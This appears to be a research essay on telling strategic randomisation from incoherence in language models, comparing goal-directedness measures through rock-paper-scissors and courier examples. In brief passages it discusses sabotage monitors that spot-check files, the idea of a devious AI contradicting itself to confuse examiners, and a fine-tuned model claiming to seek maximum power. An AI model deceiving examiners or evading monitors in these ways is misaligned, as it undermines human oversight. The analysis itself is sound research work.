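Whether adopting a strategy is evidence about the situation one faces is a better test than whether there is an opponent. Gibbard thought this was the important question. He was replying to another philosopher, McClennen, who had argued that playing against a rational agent calls for a fundamentally different kind of rationality from dealing with nature. The courier's strategy is evidence of this kind if the ambusher can anticipate it, but a model's way of answering a chemistry question normally is not.

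The distinction matters for safety testing. A tester who studies a model's earlier replies and adapts the next attempt may be an opponent, while one who reads fixed questions from a list is not. A model that has time to inspect only one file in five for sabotage should choose the files unpredictably if the saboteur might learn its habits.

Some variation is useful even when nobody is trying to predict it. The commenter who raised the games objection also mentioned exploration and creative writing, where a model that always produced the same story would be of little use. Other variation comes from faults. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* argues that error-incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Variation may also come from deliberate mixing, but a tester should consider this explanation only if the task gives the model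 a reason to mix.

### What majority voting does to a mixed strategy

People who regard all variation as noise may try to remove it. A common method with language models is to sample many answers and act on the most frequent one. This works well if the model is usually right and its mistakes are scattered, but it can ruin a mixed strategy.

The courier's best strategy is to take road A with probability two sevenths and road B otherwise. Suppose the courier draws several times with these probabilities before each trip, instead of once, and takes the road that comes up more often. The courier will then usually take B, because it is the more likely result of each draw. The table assumes that the ambusher knows this procedure and chooses the best response to it.

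| Draws in each vote | Chance that the courier takes A | Deliveries that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 78.6% |
| 3 | 19.8% | 75.9% |
| 9 | 8.2% | 72.5% |
| 31 | 0.6% | 70.2% |

With enough draws, the courier takes B on almost every trip. This makes the choices almost perfectly consistent but lowers the success rate to 70 per cent, the same as for a courier who never mixes.

The damage comes from picking the most common answer, not from combining answers as such. In their ensembling experiment, Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the options. A courier who averaged many statements of the odds and then drew once from the average would still take A two sevenths of the time.

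Voting wouldn't harm a player who mixes evenly in rock-paper-scissors either, as long as ties are broken at random, because each move is equally likely to win the vote. But a player with a slight preference for rock would play it more often as the votes got larger, and would become easier to exploit.

### Mistaking disorder for strategy

Varied behaviour need not have a clever purpose, even though optimal players vary their choices. Someone who has forgotten the rules of rock-paper-scissors and picks at random will produce the same record as an expert.

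Unpredictability is poor evidence of ability in general. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that an AI could surprise people by searching options they find hard to think about, even if it is less competent than they are overall. A reader in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* made the same point by asking whether a coin is an intelligent optimiser.

A strategic explanation would be far-fetched for the insecure-code model, although a devious system might in principle contradict itself to confuse its examiners. When Graham and colleagues asked the model about goals its developers had not intended, one answer was that it always strove for maximum power, and another was that it wanted to make the world a better place. The model also contradicted itself on questions where confusing anyone would achieve nothing, and some of its answers were absurd. Graham and colleagues hypothesise that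 the original model's training towards harmless behaviour was mixing with the new malicious habits.

The pattern of variation alone may not distinguish disorder from strategy. When Graham and colleagues varied the wording of their questions, most of the inconsistent models' variation was unrelated to the wording. An optimal mixer would produce the same pattern, since its moves should not depend on the wording. A player who showed rock after a polite request, paper after a rude one and scissors after a neutral one would have the optimal overall frequencies, but would lose every round to an opponent who had noticed the connection.

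### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

A player's results can reveal a purpose that individual moves do not. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asked what it means to believe that the chess champion Garry Kasparov is better than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player would predict the same move for both in any position, the one that looks best to the weak player. The belief is still testable, because anyone who holds it expects Kasparov to win.

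In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can predict the destination without being able to predict any of the turns. He needs to know that the friend wants to get him there and can plan a route, but not where the journey starts.

These examples differ slightly from mixing. Chess does not require randomness, so a stronger observer would predict more of Kasparov's moves, and a passenger with a map would predict more of the turns, but nobody can get better at predicting a fair random draw. In the examples and in mixing, though, an observer who looked only at separate actions would miss what those actions have in common.

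Readers reasonably objected that a pinball's path is also hard to predict, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, and nobody credits gravity with intelligence. One reply was that water never flows uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later, whereas a driver will go away from the airport to get round a closed road. Another reader pointed out that a thermostat keeps a room at a known temperature although nobody can say when the heating will switch on. A steady result in changing conditions is therefore evidence of a controller, but possibly a very simple one.

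How well results separate a skilled mixer from a disordered one also depends on the game. Over 1,000 trips against an ambusher who knows the odds, a courier who takes A two sevenths of the time will get about 786 deliveries through, give or take about 30. If the courier tosses a fair coin instead, the ambusher will always watch A. About 700 deliveries will then get through, made up of half of the 500 or so on A and 90 per cent of those on B. In rock-paper-scissors, the expert and the player who has forgotten the rules will both break even on average, because picking at random is the right strategy. Making a win with rock count double would separate them, since only the expert would have a reason to favour paper.

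## Measures that judge the strategy instead of the single action

Variance scores go wrong in games because they treat each move as a separate answer. A measure that scores the whole strategy might do better. Four rock-paper-scissors players make a useful test:

- The *mixer* understands the game and draws each move with a probability of one third, so that nobody can predict the next one.
- The *fumbler* means to show rock every time, but has so little control that each shape comes out a third of the time, whatever came before.
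- The *rock player* means to show rock and does.
- The *cycler* shows rock, paper and scissors in that order, over and over.

If coherence means steadily pursuing the aim of winning, a good measure should rate the mixer above the other three.

### Exploitability and regret

Exploitability, the amount a strategy loses to an opponent who knows it, is 0 for the mixer and the fumbler and 1, the maximum, for the rock player and the cycler. An examiner has to calculate exploitability from the complete strategy, because the cycler and the mixer have the same overall frequencies. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) judges language models similarly, by how they would fare against an adversary that knows their strategy.

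Regret is how much higher a player's payoff would have been if they had always played the single action that turned out best. It depends on the opponent the player faced. The table gives the average regret per round over a long match, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Opponent | Mixer or fumbler | Rock player | Cycler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always scissors | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always paper | 1 | 2 | 1 |
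| Mixes evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays one step ahead of the cycler | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Against an opponent who always shows scissors, the rock player looks perfect and the mixer looks poor, having broken even when rock would have won every round. Against an even mixer all four have no regret, apart from luck. (In a match of 300 rounds, whichever move turned out best would have earned about 0.05 a round.)

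The worst-case regret over all opponents is 2 for the rock player but 1 for both the mixer and the cycler, so it does not reveal the cycler's weakness. Even so, a player can keep regret low against every opponent only by adapting, as the computer does in counterfactual regret minimisation, and none of these four players adapts. Regret is therefore a better measure of how well a player learns than of whether a fixed strategy makes sense.

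### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps to predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a score called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given goal, the calculation has three steps:

1. For every average payoff that the system could achieve, find the most random strategy that achieves it. These strategies stand for goal-seekers at every level of skill.
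2. Find the one that best predicts the actual behaviour, measured by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each action taken.
3. Subtract the score of a forecaster who gives every action the same probability.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that can see whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also assigns that move a probability of 80 per cent, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing left or right with equal probability scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference between the two scores, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for two options.

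Now take the mixer. Suppose a model predicts rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, s and t. Since each move comes up a third of the time, the model's advantage over even guessing is

(ln r + ln s + ln t)/3 − ln(1/3).

The first term is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the three probabilities. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, which here is one third, so the advantage is never above zero. It equals zero when all three probabilities are one third, and that prediction is always among the candidates. The mixer's MEG is therefore zero for any goal the examiner considers.

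MacDermott and colleagues wanted the score to be lowest for completely random actions and highest for uniquely optimal ones. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who responds to the player's odds, choosing each move with equal probability is both completely random and uniquely optimal. This conflict cannot arise in their framework because there is always an optimal deterministic strategy. That follows from the convexity argument, which fails when the environment reacts to how the player chooses.

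Every player's MEG for winning is also zero in the earlier game where a win with rock counts double, if the opponent plays the equilibrium odds of a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. Every move then earns the same on average, so all strategies achieve the same average payoff, and the most random of them is the even mixture. An examiner who lets the measure search for any values attached to the moves themselves will get 0.06 for the correct mixture, but that score reflects a mild preference for paper, not a wish to win.

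The score can also be too high. The rock player gets 1.10, the maximum for three options, if the supposed goal concerns the player's own moves. So does the cycler, if the model can take the last move into account. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic strategy is maximally directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative. The rock player also gets 1.10 for the goal of winning against someone who always shows paper, despite losing every round, because the worst possible strategy scores the same as the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign would correct this.

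They also say that MEG measures evidence of a goal, and that a lack of evidence does not mean there is no goal. On that reading, the mixer's score of zero is fair, because an even record in a symmetric game gives no more reason to infer a goal than to infer chance.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. The system may be a *device*, which reacts mechanically to its situation, or an *agent*, which does whatever serves some goal, with occasional mistakes. The method starts with a 50 per cent probability that the system is an agent, then updates it on the observed behaviour using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

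They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The method assigned a probability close to 1 to the triangle being a device when it ran in circles for 25 steps, and to it being an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon. The method still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

The formulas can be adapted to the four players. Suppose a device's next move depends on its last one, and an agent is trying to beat an opponent it believes favours one particular move. If the rock player opens with rock and then plays it 30 more times, this record has a probability of 1/496 under the device formula and 1/93 under the agent formula. The probability that the player is an agent is then 496/(496 + 93), or 84 per cent. The table shows minus the natural logarithm of each record's probability under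 each formula, so a lower number means a better explanation. The mixer's values are for a record in which each move follows each other move about equally often.

| | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer or fumbler | 37.6 | 34.5 | 96% |
| Rock player | 6.2 | 4.5 | 84% |
| Cycler | 12.6 | 34.5 | Almost 0 |

The mixer's 96 per cent is an accident. The agent scores better than the device only because it has fewer adjustable parameters, and extra parameters don't help when the record has no pattern. Giving every move a probability of one third would score 33.0, which is better than either explanation. If the device's moves did not depend on the previous move, the 96 per cent would fall to 74 per cent.

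Orseau and colleagues found the opposite when their triangle moved at random for 100 steps: they put the probability that it was a device at 92 per cent. There too, guessing evenly among the moves would have scored 138.6, better than the device's 141.6 and the agent's 144.1. For random behaviour, the verdict depends on which explanations the examiner includes. An examiner could add an agent that mixes on purpose, which would score 33.0 on the mixer's record, but a device that fumbles at random would score the same.

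### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Failing at a task may show a lack of ability and not a lack of purpose. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two with the formula

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model is capable of − random result).

Researchers first tested how well each model could do the parts of a task, such as estimating the height of a block from noisy measurements. From this they predicted how well it should do at the whole task, such as building the tallest tower from two blocks. The score compares the model's actual performance with this prediction, so a model with weak skills that made full use of them would score 1. Most of the models tested, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements.

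The "random result" comes from choosing uniformly at random, which is how the mixer plays. The mixer's result, the random result and the best possible result are all zero in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the player's strategy, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model find its way through small mazes. They measured how often its steps were optimal and how far its probabilities were from those of an optimal strategy, which they assumed chooses evenly among equally good steps. By this measure, the mixer's distance from the optimal strategy is zero and the rock player's is 0.32 (with natural logarithms). The cycler's is also 0.32 if the examiner compares the probabilities separately after each previous move. Accuracy does not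 distinguish the four players, because every move is optimal against an opponent who chooses evenly, so they all score 100 per cent.

### Why the mixer and the fumbler always tie

The next table lists the scores. The first row uses the logarithmic form of Hägele and colleagues' error-incoherence, with paper marked as the correct answer.

| Measure | Mixer | Fumbler | Rock player | Cycler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
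| Error-incoherence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Exploitability | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst regret against any opponent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| MEG for winning, against an even opponent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MEG for the player's own moves | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Probability of an agent | 96% | 96% | 84% | Almost 0 |
| Distance from the even mixture | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The mixer and the fumbler tie in every row. Each produces any particular list of n moves with probability (1/3)^n, whatever the opponent does. Any measure based only on the moves must therefore give both players each possible score with the same probability, however long they play.

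Two systems that make the same moves can differ in what produces those moves, and so in what they would do in other situations. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this difference in *Discovering Agents* to define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A stone that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They criticise Orseau and colleagues' method for considering only what a system actually does, because this can make an accidental success look purposeful.

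Another approach is to examine a model's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs to do this, and recovered a rough map of the maze and some of the model's planned steps. The model's moves were broadly consistent with both. A similar method might show whether a model had computed the probabilities before it chose a move.

### Changing the payoffs

In the game where a win with rock counts double, the mixer should switch to the new equilibrium odds, while the fumbler will still play each move a third of the time. On average, about 50 rounds are enough to make one explanation 20 times as likely as the other.

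The change also fixes Everitt and colleagues' formula. Against an opponent who knows the strategy, playing each move equally often now loses a third of a point per round, while the correct mixture breaks even. The mixer scores 1, the fumbler 0, the rock player −2 and the cycler −3.

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested people and six language models with payoffs equivalent to these, chosen because they distinguish equilibrium play from even play. They also checked whether a player's next move depended on the result of the last round. It did for 36 of 90 people and in 63 of 126 model runs, far more than chance would produce.

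Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six newer models Goeree and Holt's matching-pennies game, in which the row player should still choose each row half the time when one of that player's prizes is raised. When the models reasoned before answering, they chose the row with the largest prize 95 to 99.7 per cent of the time, much as people had.

In the symmetric version of the game, Gemma 4, a model from Google, always picked whichever row the instructions listed first. Foster had listed each row first in half of the prompts, so the model chose each row in exactly half of its 1,440 replies, as equilibrium requires. An opponent who knew the order of the list could still have predicted every choice.

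A player who wants to win can still fail this test, either because they cannot calculate the new odds or because of what they believe about their opponent. If the mixer expects the opponent to keep playing evenly after the value of rock doubles, the best reply is to play rock every time, which earns an average of a third of a point a round. Foster's models may have been in a similar position. One of them, GPT-6 Luna, chose the left column 23 per cent of the time when the equilibrium was 12.5 per cent, and the row with the big prize was the better choice against a column player like that.

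Passing does not prove much about the player either if someone else worked out its strategy. A program that looks up the odds for each game in a table would pass until it was given a game the table did not cover. Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that most trained game-playing programs are not agents, because they stop adapting once training ends. They treat the training process as the agent instead.

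### Removing the opponent

Suppose a machine pays a dollar for paper and nothing for rock or scissors. The mixer no longer has an opponent to deceive, so it should show paper every time. The fumbler, even if it wants the dollar, will still show paper only a third of the time. The test works only if one option is better than the others.

This test detects poor control more reliably than it detects a lack of aims. It can also misjudge people who randomise well in games, because experiments by Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that many people vary their choices even when one option is plainly better.

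A predictable opponent is a milder version of the test, because a purposeful player should stop mixing and start exploiting it. Zheng and colleagues used a bot that repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its previous move would have beaten. People finished almost 25 points ahead of the bot on average, while the models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, finished more than 15 points behind. Playing the equilibrium odds would have broken even, so the models were evidently neither exploiting the bot nor protecting themselves from it. Newer models may do better.

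### Offering a randomising device

A player who wants to mix but has trouble doing so should welcome a die or a random number generator, but the rock player and the fumbler have no use for one because they both want to show rock.

*Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that language models could work out the right mixture in an uneven matching-pennies game but failed to carry it out. Foster tested execution separately by removing the opponent and the payoffs and telling the models what probabilities to use. None could follow those probabilities reliably without help. A record of their earlier choices did not solve the problem, but access to random numbers sharply improved their accuracy.

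In the game itself, where they had to choose the odds as well, most models remained exploitable even with the random numbers.

Whether a player accepts the device is weak evidence on its own, since some may use it merely because the experimenter offered it, and an expert mixer may refuse it because they don't need it. How the player uses the result is more informative. A player who draws a number, applies the right cut-off and keeps to the answer shows an intention to mix that no list of moves could reveal, while one who keeps drawing until rock comes up shows no such intention.

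### Larger games

All these tests need a standard of correct play, which is easy to calculate for two players and three moves but soon becomes impractical to calculate in larger games. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and the other has to work out which. They point out that the computation needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MEG avoids some of this computation by treating the other mouse as part of a fixed environment, but then it leaves out the reason for bluffing. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Their conclusion seems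 too strong for small games, where an examiner who knows the rules and the strategy can calculate exploitability exactly.

With three or more players, exploitability has no simple meaning. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a dollar. If all three toss fair coins, everyone breaks even on average, and this is an equilibrium. But if two of them always show heads, the third, still tossing a coin, loses an average of a dollar a round. The third player's strategy has an exploitability of one dollar when measured against the equilibrium payoff, but zero when measured against the best average result a player can guarantee if the other two work together, because no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss. The examiner must therefore decide whether to assume that the others will work together against the player, which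 cannot be determined from the player's own strategy.
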